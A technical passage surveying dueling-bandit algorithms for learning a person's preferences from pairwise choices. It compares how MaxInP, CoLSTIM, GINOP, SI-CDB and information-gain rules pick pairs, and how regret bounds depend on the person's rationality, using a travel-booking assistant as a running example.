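Suppose the baseline always offers the sleeper, with β = 5 and α = 0.05. The sleeper scores 0.40, so the assistant needs an average of at least 0.38. Showing the flight and the coach scores 0.20. After ten rounds of showing the sleeper with something worse, each scoring 0.02 above the required average, the assistant could show this pair and still meet the requirement.

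The assistant doesn't know the true scores, so the algorithm uses its confidence set to calculate a guaranteed minimum score for its preferred pair. It shows that pair if the running total is certain to stay above the requirement, and otherwise falls back on the baseline. Earlier methods for numerical payoffs simply choose the baseline, but here that would mean showing the sleeper against itself, which would teach the assistant nothing. Deb and colleagues therefore pair the baseline with the most informative partner that could still be the best option. For example, a question about the sleeper and the coach always meets the requirement and still gives 4.0 units of information about how the traveller trades comfort against price, compared with 6.25 for the flight and the coach.

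Deb and colleagues prove that the constraint adds an amount of regret that does not grow with the number of rounds, but the bound contains κ²/α², which is 9 million for the κ of 150 from the previous section. Their simulations are more encouraging. In a test with linear utilities, 10 features, 50 options and 10,000 rounds, the unconstrained method's average score fell to 84% of the baseline's and stayed below the required 95% for about the first 100 rounds. The conservative method never fell below 99%, and its regret was 1.39 times the unconstrained method's. Always choosing the baseline gave 3.5 times the regret of the conservative method. In a second test, with non-linear utilities, the conservative method had 2.69 times the regret of the unconstrained method. In the linear test, Deb and colleagues shrank the confidence radius by hand, to 5% of its theoretical value for the conservative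 method, so their theory does not guarantee the safety observed there.

The system also needs the baseline's scores, or at least bounds on them, which requires a rough figure for how far the baseline falls short of an option the system hasn't yet identified. Like weak regret, the constraint counts only the better option in each pair, so the worse one can be arbitrarily bad, even though a boundedly rational traveller will sometimes book it.

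## How do the algorithms choose which pair to show?

An assistant that has to explore needs a rule for choosing which two trips to show, based on its estimate and its uncertainty. In most published rules, the assistant refits θ̂ after each answer and recalculates a half-width w(x, y) for every pair of options. The true utility gap between x and y should lie within w(x, y) of the estimated gap. The half-width is a radius times the length of the feature difference x − y, measured with V⁻¹ or H⁻¹ as in the earlier intervals. The rules differ in how they trade off high estimated utility against a large half-width.

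### Drop the losers, then show the most uncertain pair

Saha and Gopalan call their first algorithm Maximum-Informative-Pair, or MaxInP. The designer sets a start-up length t₀ and a radius η, and the assistant then does the following:

1. Show random pairs for t₀ rounds.
2. Fit θ̂ by maximum likelihood and compute V = Σ zzᵀ over all questions so far.
3. Keep x as a candidate if θ̂·(x − y) + η‖x − y‖_V⁻¹ is positive for every other option y.
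4. Show the two candidates with the largest ‖x − y‖_V⁻¹, record the answer and go back to step 2.

An option remains a candidate until another option is clearly better. Step 4 does not take utility into account, so a mediocre option is as likely to appear as a good one if the assistant is unsure about it.

Regret still shrinks as the intervals narrow. If the intervals contain the true differences, the best option x* is always a candidate. The estimated gap between x* and any other candidate x is less than w(x*, x), so the true gap is less than 2w(x*, x). The pair shown has the largest half-width of any candidate pair, so neither of its options can be worse than x* by more than twice that half-width. Once only one candidate remains, the algorithm shows it in both slots.

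### A leader and a challenger

Checking every pair is slow in a large catalogue. Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier (2022), in *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models*, propose picking the two options one after the other. Their algorithm, CoLSTIM, also begins with random pairs and then repeats these steps:

1. Fit θ̂ and compute V.
2. Flip a weighted coin. On heads, draw a separate random number εₓ for each option x, and on tails draw one number for all of them. Clip any extreme values.
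3. The leader is the option with the largest θ̂·x + εₓ‖x‖_V⁻¹.
4. The challenger is the option x with the largest θ̂·(x − leader) + c‖x − leader‖_V⁻¹, where c is a constant.

The random numbers come from the distribution that the designer assumes for the person's errors, which is the Gumbel distribution if the person is Boltzmann-rational. The assistant therefore picks the leader roughly as a person picks a favourite in the random utility model. The noise gets smaller as the estimate improves, because ‖x‖_V⁻¹ shrinks. The challenger is the option with the highest optimistic estimate of its chance of beating the leader. The same procedure works with any known error distribution that makes the choice probability increase with the utility gap, such as Thurstone's normal errors.

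*Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) uses the same plan but replaces the weighted sum with a neural network. The leader is the option that the network rates highest. One version picks the challenger optimistically, as CoLSTIM does. The other uses Thompson sampling. For each option, the assistant randomly draws a value for its advantage over the leader from a normal distribution centred on the estimated advantage. It then shows the option with the highest draw as the challenger.

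### Both options at once

A leader chosen alone may be a poor partner for any informative question. Ben Yahmed and colleagues choose both options in one step. Their algorithm, GINOP, fits the utilities û by maximum likelihood and shows the pair that maximises

û(x) + û(y) + ω(x, y),

where ω(x, y) is the largest disagreement about the gap between x and y among all the utility functions in the confidence set. For an ellipsoid, ω is the full width of the interval, 2w. An option paired with itself has ω = 0, so the rule avoids showing duplicates until the assistant is nearly certain.

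Ben Yahmed and colleagues prove that the average regret of a round is at most ω for the pair on show. The argument takes a few lines. The assistant could have shown x* with x, or x* with y, and neither pair scored higher than the pair it chose. Adding those two inequalities and cancelling gives

[û(x*) − û(x) + ω(x*, x)] + [û(x*) − û(y) + ω(x*, y)] ≤ 2ω(x, y).

If the true utilities are in the confidence set, the first bracket is at least the true gap between x* and x, and the second is at least the true gap between x* and y. The two gaps add up to twice the average regret, so the regret cannot exceed ω(x, y).

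GINOP also measures uncertainty differently from MaxInP and CoLSTIM, which use V. With linear utility, GINOP uses a curvature-weighted matrix like H. If two pairs have equally long feature differences but one is a tie and the other has a gap of 1, V gives their answers equal weight, whereas H at β = 5 gives the answer about the tie 38 times as much weight as the other. An assistant that uses V can therefore overestimate how much it has learned from a series of saturated questions.

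### The same catalogue under each rule

Take the four trips again, and suppose that the assistant's estimate happens to be right, θ̂ = (0.8, 0.6), but that it can't yet be confident of this. To isolate the selection rules, give all of them the same intervals, with w equal to r times the plain length of the feature difference. Early on, r might be 1:

| Pair | Estimated gap | Half-width w | Sum of utilities | GINOP score |
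|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day train and sleeper | 0.08 | 0.45 | 1.88 | 2.77 |
| Day train and coach | 0.28 | 0.54 | 1.68 | 2.76 |
| Day train and flight | 0.28 | 0.61 | 1.68 | 2.90 |
| Sleeper and coach | 0.20 | 0.92 | 1.60 | 3.44 |
| Sleeper and flight | 0.20 | 0.22 | 1.60 | 2.05 |
| Flight and coach | 0 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 3.40 |

MaxInP keeps all four trips. It barely keeps the flight, because the flight trails the sleeper by 0.20 and the half-width for that pair is 0.22. The flight and the coach are then the most uncertain pair, so MaxInP shows the traveller the two worst trips.

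When its noise is zero, CoLSTIM picks the day train as the leader. The sleeper has the highest optimistic score of the challengers (0.37, compared with 0.33 for the flight and 0.26 for the coach), so CoLSTIM shows the day train and the sleeper. If the noise makes the sleeper the leader instead, the coach becomes the challenger.

GINOP shows the sleeper and the coach, a pair that narrowly beats the flight and the coach. Neither is the top-rated trip, but they differ a lot and are both better on average than the pair MaxInP shows.

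These choices differ in what they take from the traveller and what they return. The table gives the average regret of each pair and its Fisher information about the direction of θ, both calculated with the true θ and β = 5:

| Rule | Pair at r = 1 | Regret | Information about the trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxInP | Flight and coach | 0.28 | 6.3 |
| CoLSTIM | Day train and sleeper | 0.04 | 1.2 |
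| GINOP | Sleeper and coach | 0.18 | 4.0 |

CoLSTIM's question adds the least regret per unit of information, 0.034 against 0.045 for the other two. But the traveller would have to answer more than five such questions to give the assistant as much information as one answer about the flight and the coach. MaxInP's choice is therefore attractive when the traveller will answer only a few questions, and CoLSTIM's when the regret from every pair shown matters.

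As the intervals narrow, the differences disappear. At r = 0.5, MaxInP has dropped the coach and the flight and shows the day train with the sleeper, as CoLSTIM does, while GINOP still shows the sleeper and the coach. At r = 0.25 all three show the day train and the sleeper, and at r = 0.05 all three show the day train twice. (In a real run, r would shrink faster in the directions that the questions had probed.)

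Thompson sampling is less predictable. If the day train leads and the standard deviation of each draw equals the half-width at r = 1, the draws for the other three trips are all negative 27% of the time. In those rounds the assistant pairs the day train with itself, so the person's choice provides no information.

### A comparator that keeps the answers informative

Zhang and colleagues designed their rule, SI-CDB, around saturation. Its target a is the option with the highest estimated utility û. To choose the comparator b, the assistant searches over every option and every utility function u in its confidence set for the combination that maximises

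J(b, u) = 2u(b) − û(b) − 2u(a).

The coefficients look arbitrary until the terms are regrouped. Apart from a constant, J equals

û(b) + 2{[u(b) − u(a)] − [û(b) − û(a)]}.

The first term favours comparators that the assistant already rates highly, and the second favours those that might do much better against the target than the assistant's current estimate.

The exact values 2, −1 and −2 come from the regret proof. Let u* be the true utility function, and let R = 2u*(x*) − u*(a) − u*(b) be the loss summed over both slots. The assistant could have chosen the comparator x* together with u*, so J(x*, u*) is at most J(b, u). Writing this out and rearranging gives

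R ≤ û(x*) − û(b) + [u*(a) − u*(b)] − 2[u(a) − u(b)].

Since a has the highest estimated utility, û(a) can replace û(x*). The right-hand side then contains only gaps between a and b, and it equals the error of û on that gap plus twice the error of u on it:

R ≤ {[û(a) − û(b)] − [u*(a) − u*(b)]} + 2{[u*(a) − u*(b)] − [u(a) − u(b)]}.

The coefficient 2 on u(b) matches the two slots in R, and the coefficient −1 on û(b) turns the leftover û(a) into the gap û(a) − û(b). No error about the unknown option x* remains. So regret can be large only when the assistant is wrong about the pair it is showing, and the person's choice between the two gives direct information about that error.

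The proof also shows why both slots matter even if the designer only cares about the target. When R is small, a and b are both nearly the best, so the gap between them is small and the answer is far from certain. If a good target is paired with a poor comparator, the question is still saturated.

With linear utility and an ellipsoid of radius ρ, the comparator is the option b that maximises û(b) + 2ρ‖b − a‖_M⁻¹, where M is the matrix that defines the ellipsoid. Zhang and colleagues point out that this expression has the same form as CoLSTIM's challenger score. The rule also picks the same comparator that GINOP would if it had to keep the top-rated option in one slot. In the trip example at r = 1, the rule shows the day train with the flight, which is a fourth answer to the same problem.

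That pair shows a weakness of the rule. Its regret is 0.14, three and a half times that of the day train and the sleeper, but it provides the same 1.2 units of information about the trade-off. Its feature difference is larger, but the answer is more predictable because the traveller picks the day train 80% of the time. The score does not include the slope of σ for the current question. Curvature enters only through the confidence set, which remains wide where earlier answers were saturated. SI-CDB may still choose saturated questions, but it limits how much they can harm the assistant over a long interaction.

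### Questions that the person can answer

Roboticists usually start from a posterior over θ and choose the question that should teach them the most. Bıyık and colleagues measure this by expected information gain, the average drop in the entropy of the posterior. For two options, the calculation is simple:

1. Draw M preference vectors from the posterior.
2. For each pair of options, compute the probability pᵢ that the person picks the first option under each vector, and the average p̄.
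3. Show the pair with the largest h(p̄) − average of h(pᵢ), where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The first term is the assistant's uncertainty about the answer. The second is how uncertain the person would be, averaged over the plausible preference vectors. A good question has an answer that the assistant can't predict but the person can give with confidence. The formula therefore favors answerable questions without the designer having to add that preference.

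The four candidate preference vectors from the Bayesian example, with the probabilities they had after the six answers, show the two terms at work. With β = 5, four of the possible next questions compare as follows, in bits:

| Question | Assistant's uncertainty | Traveller's uncertainty | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight or coach | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.113 |
| Sleeper or coach | 0.986 | 0.874 | 0.112 |
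| Day train or coach | 0.851 | 0.808 | 0.043 |
| Sleeper or flight | 0.830 | 0.829 | 0.001 |

The assistant is unsure whether the traveller would choose the sleeper or the flight. But all four candidates predict nearly the same probability, so the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the traveller, and the assistant would learn almost nothing from the answer. The top two questions are practically tied. The assistant finds the choice between the sleeper and the coach harder to predict, but the traveller would also find it harder to predict, by the same amount.

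Information gain does not depend on utility, so it does not favour the sleeper over the flight. Bıyık and colleagues allow the designer to subtract a cost from each question's gain, such as the time it takes to answer or the number of similar questions the person has already seen. A designer could include expected regret in the same way, which would break the tie in favour of the sleeper and the coach. Bıyık and colleagues also prove that the robot should stop asking when every remaining question's cost exceeds its gain. At a cost of 0.05 bits per question, the assistant would ask the person to compare the coach with the sleeper or the flight, and would stop if neither comparison were available.

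The rule scores only the next question. Planning the best sequence, with each question depending on earlier answers, is NP-hard in general, meaning that no fast method for it is known. For an older rule, volume removal, choosing greedily provably comes close to the best sequence by that rule's own measure. Information gain has no such guarantee, but the guarantee for volume removal is of little use here because it is the flawed rule from the earlier experiment, which gives a perfect score to a pair of identical clips.

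The robot in this work also learns from demonstrations, in which the person steers it through the task. Bıyık and colleagues prove that it should collect these before asking any questions. A demonstration provides the same information whenever it comes, but the robot can choose better questions once it has a rough idea of θ.

### When only the final recommendation counts

MaxInP, CoLSTIM, GINOP and SI-CDB all avoid options that look poor, because their designers count the utility of every option shown. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues studied the case where only the final recommendation matters. They used a logistic bandit, in which the system shows one option at a time and the person accepts it with probability σ(θ·x). The most attractive options can then be the least informative, because the person almost always accepts them.

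The algorithm MULOG scores an option x by √σ′(θ·x) × ‖x‖_L⁻¹. It finds each option's highest score over all θ in the confidence set, then shows the option whose highest score is largest. The second factor is the usual uncertainty in the direction of x, and the first factor reduces the score where σ is flat. L is a version of H that uses the smallest slope compatible with the confidence set, so the system never overestimates what it has learned. A lighter variant, THATS, replaces the second factor with the dot product of x and a single random vector drawn from a normal distribution with covariance L⁻¹.

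Liu and colleagues tested MULOG and THATS on a catalogue of 128 attractive options, all in the flat part of σ, with eight unknown weights. Both methods needed several thousand rounds to reduce the loss of the final recommendation to 0.01. Adding 14 "probes", options that the person would accept far less often but about which their answers were much less predictable, cut this to a few hundred rounds in most of the 100 runs. Ordinary Thompson sampling and uniformly random choice benefited less from the probes, and less consistently, because neither prioritises them.

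The finding applies only partly to comparisons. In a duel, saturation depends on the gap in utility between the options, which can be zero even when both are excellent, so high utility alone doesn't make a question uninformative. But the best options in a catalogue are often similar, which does make comparing them uninformative. If uncertainty is equal in every direction, a score like MULOG's would again select the flight and the coach from the four trips. An assistant that can ask ten questions before the traveller books should probably use a rule of this kind or information gain, but one whose suggestions the traveller acts on every week should not.

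### How GINOP performed against the others

Ben Yahmed and colleagues compared GINOP with eight rival methods on simulated people. Each test had 30 options and 2,000 rounds, and the results are averages over 20 runs:

| Utility function | Details | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 10, 15 or 20 features | MaxInP, CoLSTIM, FGTS.CDB |
| Ackley function, a curve with many local peaks and dips | Options evenly spaced from −5 to 5 | POP-BO, MaxMinLCB, MR-LPF |
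| Cosine of a weighted sum | 10 features | The two neural methods of Verma and colleagues |

FGTS.CDB is a Thompson sampling method. In the second test, all the methods represent utility with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two options are. POP-BO keeps one option from the previous round and picks the other optimistically, MaxMinLCB uses a game-theoretic rule, and MR-LPF works in phases.

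GINOP had lower regret than every rival except MR-LPF, which did about equally well. Ben Yahmed and colleagues attribute the gap to κ, which appears in the regret bounds or settings of all the other rivals but not in the main term of the bound for GINOP or MR-LPF.

The results are consistent with that explanation but don't rule out others. Saturation was mild in the linear test, which limited the length of θ to 2, so the person picked the better option at most 98% of the time and κ was at most about 57. The settings of the competing algorithms also matter. CoLSTIM began with a random phase of 30 rounds per feature, which took up 300 of the 2,000 rounds with 10 features and 600 with 20. Its exploration constants did not include κ. For MaxInP, the paper says only that it needed no particular tuning. With the radius from its regret proof, which would be well over 100 here, MaxInP could hardly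 have eliminated any option in 2,000 rounds and would have asked about the most uncertain pairs throughout.

These tests suggest that GINOP, as configured, works well for people who follow the Boltzmann model. Testing whether it is better to choose both options jointly than to choose a leader first would require giving both rules the same intervals and start-up phase.

### Computing cost and advance knowledge

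With n options, the methods differ mainly in how many scores they have to compute each round after refitting θ̂:

| Method | Scores per round | What the designer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| MaxInP | One or two per pair | Start-up length; radius η, which depends on κ |
| CoLSTIM | 2n | Start-up length; error distribution; clipping threshold; coin probabilities; constant c |
| GINOP | One per pair | Bound on the utilities; scale of ω |
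| SI-CDB, linear with an ellipsoid | 2n | Bound on the utilities; radius ρ |
| Information gain | M per pair | Prior; β; a cost per question if the system is to stop by itself |

The catalogue of 91 trips has 4,095 pairs, so any of these methods would run instantly on a laptop. With 10,000 options there are 50 million pairs, but CoLSTIM computes only 20,000 scores. Bengs and colleagues cite this efficiency as one of its main advantages. Information gain multiplies the work by the number of sampled vectors, so with 1,000 samples even the 91 trips require computing about four million probabilities per question.

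CoLSTIM is fast but needs the most settings, although most have default values. Its most demanding requirement is that the designer specify the error distribution. If the designer assumes Gumbel errors and the person's errors follow another distribution, both the fit and the noise used to pick the leader are wrong. The other methods in the table depend on the same assumption through the likelihood.

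When the utility function is not linear, choosing the pair can become the hardest step. Ben Yahmed and colleagues leave efficient computation for general utility functions to future work. SI-CDB must search jointly over options and utility functions in every round. For a neural network, Zhang and colleagues suggest updating the previous round's network with a few gradient steps. The assistant would then alternately adjust the comparator and the utility function, discarding any result outside the confidence set. Their guarantee assumes that the assistant solves the search problem exactly, so it does not cover this shortcut.

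## How does regret depend on how rational the person is?

A more rational traveller makes fewer accidental picks, so the assistant should settle on the day train sooner and lose less utility on the way. Yet for years the published guarantees suggested the opposite, because their upper bounds on regret increased exponentially with the rationality parameter β. The conflict comes from how the older proofs treat saturated questions, and newer proofs have removed most of it.

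### From confidence widths to d√T

Most regret proofs in this field multiply a confidence radius by the total uncertainty of the pairs shown. MaxInP, which shows the most uncertain pair among the surviving candidates, is the simplest case. Let w = βθ, the vector that the assistant actually estimates, and for the moment value each option at w·x. With d features and T rounds, the proof by Saha and Gopalan has three steps:

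1. If the confidence set contains w, the regret of a round is at most 2r‖z‖_V⁻¹, where z is the feature difference of the pair on show and r is the radius of the set.
2. This radius, given in full earlier, is roughly κ√d if we ignore logarithms.
3. The uncertainties ‖z‖_V⁻¹ add up to at most about √(dT), again ignoring logarithms.

The third step holds because the assistant cannot stay uncertain about everything. Each question multiplies the determinant of V by 1 + ‖z‖²_V⁻¹, so a question the assistant is very uncertain about raises the determinant a lot. But if all feature vectors have length at most 1, the determinant cannot exceed (4T/d)^d. The squared uncertainties therefore sum to at most a small multiple of d log T, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this into a bound of √(dT) on the sum of the uncertainties themselves.

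Multiplying the radius by the total uncertainty gives κd√T. If we leave κ aside for now, total regret grows like d√T, and the average regret per round falls like d/√T.

### Dividing by β

The traveller cares about θ·x, which is w·x divided by β. Dividing the bound by β gives a utility regret of about d√T/β.

This result is derived from the published bounds and is not a separate theorem. It assumes that the person follows the Boltzmann model with the same β for every question and that the designer knows an upper limit on the length of w. It also assumes that no constant in the bound grows with that length, which is only partly true.

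This result agrees with the earlier calculation of how much information an answer gives. A choice between two nearly equal options gives about β²/4 of information per unit of squared feature difference. The standard error of the estimate is therefore proportional to 1/β, and so is the utility the assistant loses by acting on that estimate.

A regret bound is useful only when it is below the most the system could lose. If utilities lie between −1 and 1, a bad pair loses about one unit per round, or about T over T rounds. The bound d√T/β drops below T when T exceeds d²/β². For 10 features, that takes 100 rounds at β = 1 and 10,000 rounds at β = 0.1. No single traveller will answer 10,000 questions, so for such an inconsistent person the designer would do better to use fewer features. With three features, the bound drops below T after 900 rounds at β = 0.1.

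These thresholds leave out constants, which are large. With 10 features, β = 1 and δ = 0.05, Saha and Gopalan's full formula gives regret below one unit per round only after about 1.4 million rounds. The useful result is the ratio, which is about a hundred times as many questions for a person who is ten times less rational.

Saha and Gopalan call the problems with the longest preference vectors θ the hardest in their simulations, because the options' scores are then far apart and a wrong choice loses more. In their setup, lengthening θ also makes the person more consistent. Here the length of θ is fixed at 1, so changing β affects the person's consistency but not the loss from a wrong choice.

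### How low can regret go?

Saha and Gopalan also prove a lower bound by imagining an assistant that sees more than the person's pick. After each round, it sees each displayed trip's utility plus Gumbel noise. The assistant could turn these numbers into picks by choosing the trip with the larger number, and by the random utility argument those picks would follow the Boltzmann model exactly. Any method that learns from picks can therefore also run on numerical payoffs, so it cannot beat the best method for payoffs. A known result for payoffs then gives a regret of at least order √(dT) once T is at least d². With noise of size 1/β, the same change of units gives a lower bound of order √(dT)/β for β of at least 1.

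The lower bound is smaller than d√T by a factor of √d, but both can be right because the achievable regret depends on the size of the catalogue. With K options per round, the second algorithm of Saha and Gopalan has regret of about √(dT log K), ignoring factors of κ. For very large catalogues, Ben Yahmed and colleagues cite a lower bound of order d√T from the paper that introduced the Thompson sampling method FGTS.CDB.

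The assistant learns less from seeing only the person's pick than it would from seeing both noisy payoffs. With Gumbel noise of size 1/β, the two payoffs carry Fisher information of β²/2 about the utility gap, while a pick between nearly equal options carries β²/4. Halving the information raises regret by a factor of about 1.4 but does not change how regret grows with d, T or β. When the gap is wide, the pick carries far less than half the information in the payoffs, which causes the problem with κ.

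### Why a rational person seemed harder to learn from

If utilities lie between −U and U, the widest possible gap is 2U, and κ = 2 + e^(2βU) + e^(−2βU). With U = 1, κ is 9.5 at β = 1 and 22,028 at β = 5. *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) also uses 22,028 to show how large κ can become. Ben Yahmed and colleagues report that the bounds for MaxInP, CoLSTIM and FGTS.CDB all contain κ as a multiplier.

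In utility units, the older bound is then κd√T/β. For U = 1 it is smallest at β = 0.77, where the person picks an option that is better by a full unit only 68% of the time. At β = 5 the bound is nearly 500 times larger. Taken at face value, this would mean that a system has lower regret when it learns from a fairly careless user than from a more rational one.

In simulations, however, regret fell as the person became more consistent, even though κ increased more than 500-fold. *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Di, Jin and colleagues, 2023) tested its algorithm, VACDB, over 4,000 rounds on a simulated person choosing among 32 options, each described by five features. To make the person steadily more consistent, it multiplied their preference vector by 0.5, 1, 2 and 4.

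The older bounds reflect how the older algorithms actually behave. MaxInP multiplies its radius by κ, so if the designer follows the theory, it takes longer to discard poor options when the person is more rational. Di and colleagues avoided this by tuning the radius of every method they tested. A satisfactory solution therefore has to change both how the algorithm measures uncertainty and how the proof adds it up.

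Wang and colleagues' bound for greedy sampling has a similar factor, e^(2η), but theirs does not come from errors in people's choices, because it appears even when the system observes numerical payoffs.

### How κ left the leading term

The proof for SI-CDB showed that when regret is low, both options offered are nearly the best, so the slope of σ is close to its maximum of ¼. Saturated questions can therefore dominate only the early rounds, and a proof that applies the worst slope to every round gives a bound that is far too loose.

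Ben Yahmed and colleagues make this precise for GINOP, which chooses both options at once. Continue to value options at w·x. Let g be the gap of the pair on show, ρ the regret of the round and ω the uncertainty about the gap. The two options fall short of the best by 2ρ in total, so g is at most 2ρ. From this it follows that

½ ≤ √σ′(g) + √(ρ/2).

If regret is small, the slope has to be near ¼. GINOP's selection rule guarantees ρ ≤ ω, so multiplying both sides by 2ω gives

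ρ ≤ 2√σ′(g) ω + √(2ρ) ω.

Now add up over all rounds, and let R be the total regret. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last terms add up to at most √(2R Σω²), which is at most R/2 + Σω². Moving R/2 to the left and doubling gives

R ≤ 4 Σ √σ′(g) ω + 2 Σω².

The first sum weights each uncertainty by the slope at that question. A saturated question has a wide ω but a small slope, so the two offset each other and the sum is about d√T, with no κ. The second sum is unweighted and can be as large as κd³, but it grows only logarithmically with T. The regret bound is therefore about d√T + κd³. As T grows, the first term becomes larger than the second, and κ does not affect how fast the first term grows.

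Zhang and colleagues reach a similar result for SI-CDB, the method with a specially chosen comparator, by dividing the rounds into two groups. In the first group, the assistant's error in estimating the gap between the two options shown is below a threshold, which keeps regret small and the slope bounded away from zero. They prove that the number of rounds in the second group, where the error is larger, grows only logarithmically with T, and they assign each of these rounds the maximum possible regret. The algorithm does not have to determine which group a round belongs to.

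For utilities of w·x between −B and B, their bound is about d√(BT) + d²B²/σ′(2B)². The factor √B in the leading term matters here because B grows with β. If θ·x lies between −1 and 1, then B = β, and the published leading terms compare as follows for β of at least 1:

| Method | Regret in units of w | Regret in utility |
|---|---|---|
| MaxInP, CoLSTIM, FGTS.CDB | κd√T | κd√T/β |
| RCDB-S, an earlier linear method | β^1.5 d√T | d√(βT) |
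| SI-CDB | d√(βT) | d√(T/β) |
| GINOP, treating the limit on w as a constant | d√T | d√T/β |

The bound for RCDB-S, which Zhang and colleagues review, has no exponential but still rises slightly with rationality (β). SI-CDB's bound falls with rationality, but only like 1/√β. GINOP's guarantee is no better than SI-CDB's once its bound includes a factor that the notation omits. The bound is written as falling like 1/β, but the threshold for GINOP's confidence set contains the factor 2S + 1, where S is the limit on the utilities and must be at least β. Including that factor multiplies the leading term by at least √β.

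Ben Yahmed and colleagues call GINOP minimax optimal, meaning that no method has a better worst-case rate. This is accurate for d and T, but not established for β. They prove that regret shrinks at least as fast as 1/√β, while the lower bound allows it to shrink as fast as 1/β. A designer can rely on regret falling as β rises, but a tenfold rise in β might reduce long-run regret by a factor of about three or by a factor of ten.

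### What the first rounds can cost

The term that still contains κ is called "lower-order" because it barely grows with T, but it can be very large. In utility units, GINOP's term is about κd³/β, which is 4.4 million for 10 features, β = 5 and utilities between −1 and 1. No round can lose more than 2 units, so the bound is uninformative for the first 2.2 million rounds. SI-CDB's term is even larger, about 2 × 10¹¹, because it contains κ². At β = 1, GINOP's term falls to 9,500, but the bound is still uninformative for the first 4,750 rounds, far more than one person could be expected to answer.

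The figure is much smaller for a catalogue whose options are close in utility, because GINOP's κ depends on the true gaps. For the four trips at β = 5, κ is 6.3 and the initial term is about 10, which is as much utility as the traveller would lose in about 60 rounds of random pairs. A designer can therefore reduce the initial term by leaving out options nobody would want, though a few of those may be the most informative.

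The exponential part probably comes mostly from the proofs. The slope of σ at the truth measures how well an answer separates the true vector from its near neighbours. Early on, the assistant also has to rule out vectors that are far away, and a rational person's answers rule those out very well. Suppose β = 5, the first option is better by 1, and the assistant believes that it is worse by 1. The expected log-likelihood ratio from a single answer is 4.9, which makes the wrong belief about 140 times less probable relative to the truth. The inequality that Zhang and colleagues use for rounds with large errors guarantees an expected log-likelihood ratio of only 0.0023.

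Saturation does slow learning when the assistant ranks two options correctly but misjudges the gap between them, as in the earlier example where it takes a gap of 1 for a gap of 2. That error causes no regret on that pair, since the assistant already knows which option is better. But it can distort the assistant's estimate of the weights and make some other option look better than it is.

For logistic bandits, where the person accepts or rejects one option at a time, Abeille and colleagues show that the initial regret depends on the catalogue. Options that the person almost always rejects are harmful, since showing them adds a lot of regret and gives little information. If there are K such options, the initial regret is at most about d² + dK. If the catalogue contains every vector of length up to 1, it is at most about d³. Their bound returns to κd² only for badly shaped catalogues, and they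 cite earlier work in which no method can learn quickly from such a catalogue. The theorems for GINOP and SI-CDB include no such refinement.

### When the person accepts or rejects one option

Abeille and colleagues also find that a flat σ can help in the long run. With accept-or-reject answers, their bound on regret is about d√(T/κ*), where κ* is one divided by the slope at the best option. They prove a matching lower bound on regret when T is at least d²κ*. A larger κ* means less regret, which looks like the opposite of every result above.

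This happens because regret is measured in acceptance probability. Suppose the assistant proposes one trip, and the traveller with β = 5 accepts it with probability σ(5 × utility). The traveller accepts the day train 99.3% of the time and the coach 97.1% of the time, so proposing the coach loses 0.28 in utility but only 2.2 percentage points of acceptance. Where the acceptance curve is flat, mistakes are hard to detect because the answers hardly vary, but mistakes also reduce acceptance probability very little. The second effect is stronger because the estimation error grows like √κ*, while the loss from a given error shrinks like 1/κ*.

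When regret is measured in utility, only the first effect remains and the rate becomes d√(κ*T). Ben Yahmed and colleagues point out that this change of measure explains the whole difference between their bound and that of Abeille and colleagues. For accept-or-reject answers about the day train at β = 5, κ* is 136. For comparisons, the corresponding value is always 4, because comparing the best option with itself gives a tie. The leading term is therefore nearly six times as large for accept-or-reject answers in this example, and the ratio grows exponentially with β.

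This gives comparisons an advantage beyond those in the opening discussion of scores, because they can still separate options that are all good enough to accept. A seller who is paid per acceptance would have little reason to care which of these options the traveller takes, but the traveller would care, because a merely acceptable trip can be much worse than the best one.

### Counting wins instead of utility

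Kayal and colleagues measure regret in win probabilities, the alternative from the opening section. An option that is worse than the best by a small gap Δ has regret σ(βΔ) − ½, or about βΔ/4. The factor of β cancels the 1/β in the utility bound, so the bound is about d√T however rational the person is.

Two systems could have the same regret in win probability while one loses 25 times as much utility as the other. In the trip example, a shortfall of 0.02 in win probability corresponds to a utility gap of 0.08 at β = 1, which is the difference between the day train and the sleeper. At β = 25, the same shortfall corresponds to a gap of 0.0032, which the traveller would hardly care about.

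Kayal and colleagues note that the constants for converting between win-probability regret and utility regret depend on the shape of σ. At β = 25, one unit of win-probability regret equals 0.16 units of utility regret if the options are close, but 2 units if their utilities differ by 1. A conversion that covers every round must use the larger figure, so a bound of d√T on win-probability regret guarantees a bound of only about 2d√T on utility regret. This guarantee no longer reflects the benefit of high rationality.

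Win probabilities are still useful inside proofs. SE-POPO, a method for training chatbots by Zhang and colleagues, first controls how often the best response would win against a fixed sampler, then improves the sampler in stages and converts the result into utility. Its bound depends polynomially, not exponentially, on the range of utilities. MR-LPF, an algorithm by Kayal and colleagues, removes κ from its bound by eliminating weak options in rounds, gradually restricting comparisons to options that the person likes about equally.

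### When the person never errs

As β goes to infinity, d√T/β goes to zero, but actual regret cannot. Even a person who never errs has to answer some questions before the system has any information about their preferences, and the initial loss from that period remains.

Di and colleagues analyze this limit using the variance of the person's answers. Their regret bound has one term proportional to d times the square root of the total variance, and another that grows with T only through logarithmic factors. They note that when the person makes no errors, the variance is zero and the regret falls to order d.

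That conclusion does not follow from letting β grow in the Boltzmann model. The leading term is also multiplied by κ, and in this model the variance of an answer equals the slope of σ. The variance is therefore at least 1/κ on every question and at least T/κ in total, so the bound is at least about d√(κT), which still grows exponentially with β. The theorem also requires a smooth σ, which a person who never errs does not have. The bound is more informative when the slopes are moderate and many answers are fairly predictable. In simulations with tuned radii, averaged over 128 runs, VACDB had lower regret than MaxInP and CoLSTIM.

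Each error-free answer shows whether θ·z is positive or negative, so it rules out every candidate vector on the wrong side of a plane. For two features with positive weights, the direction of θ lies within a 90° range, and seven questions that each halve the range would reduce it to 0.7°. At β = 5, by contrast, even 100 answers about the flight and the coach left a standard error of at least 2.3°.

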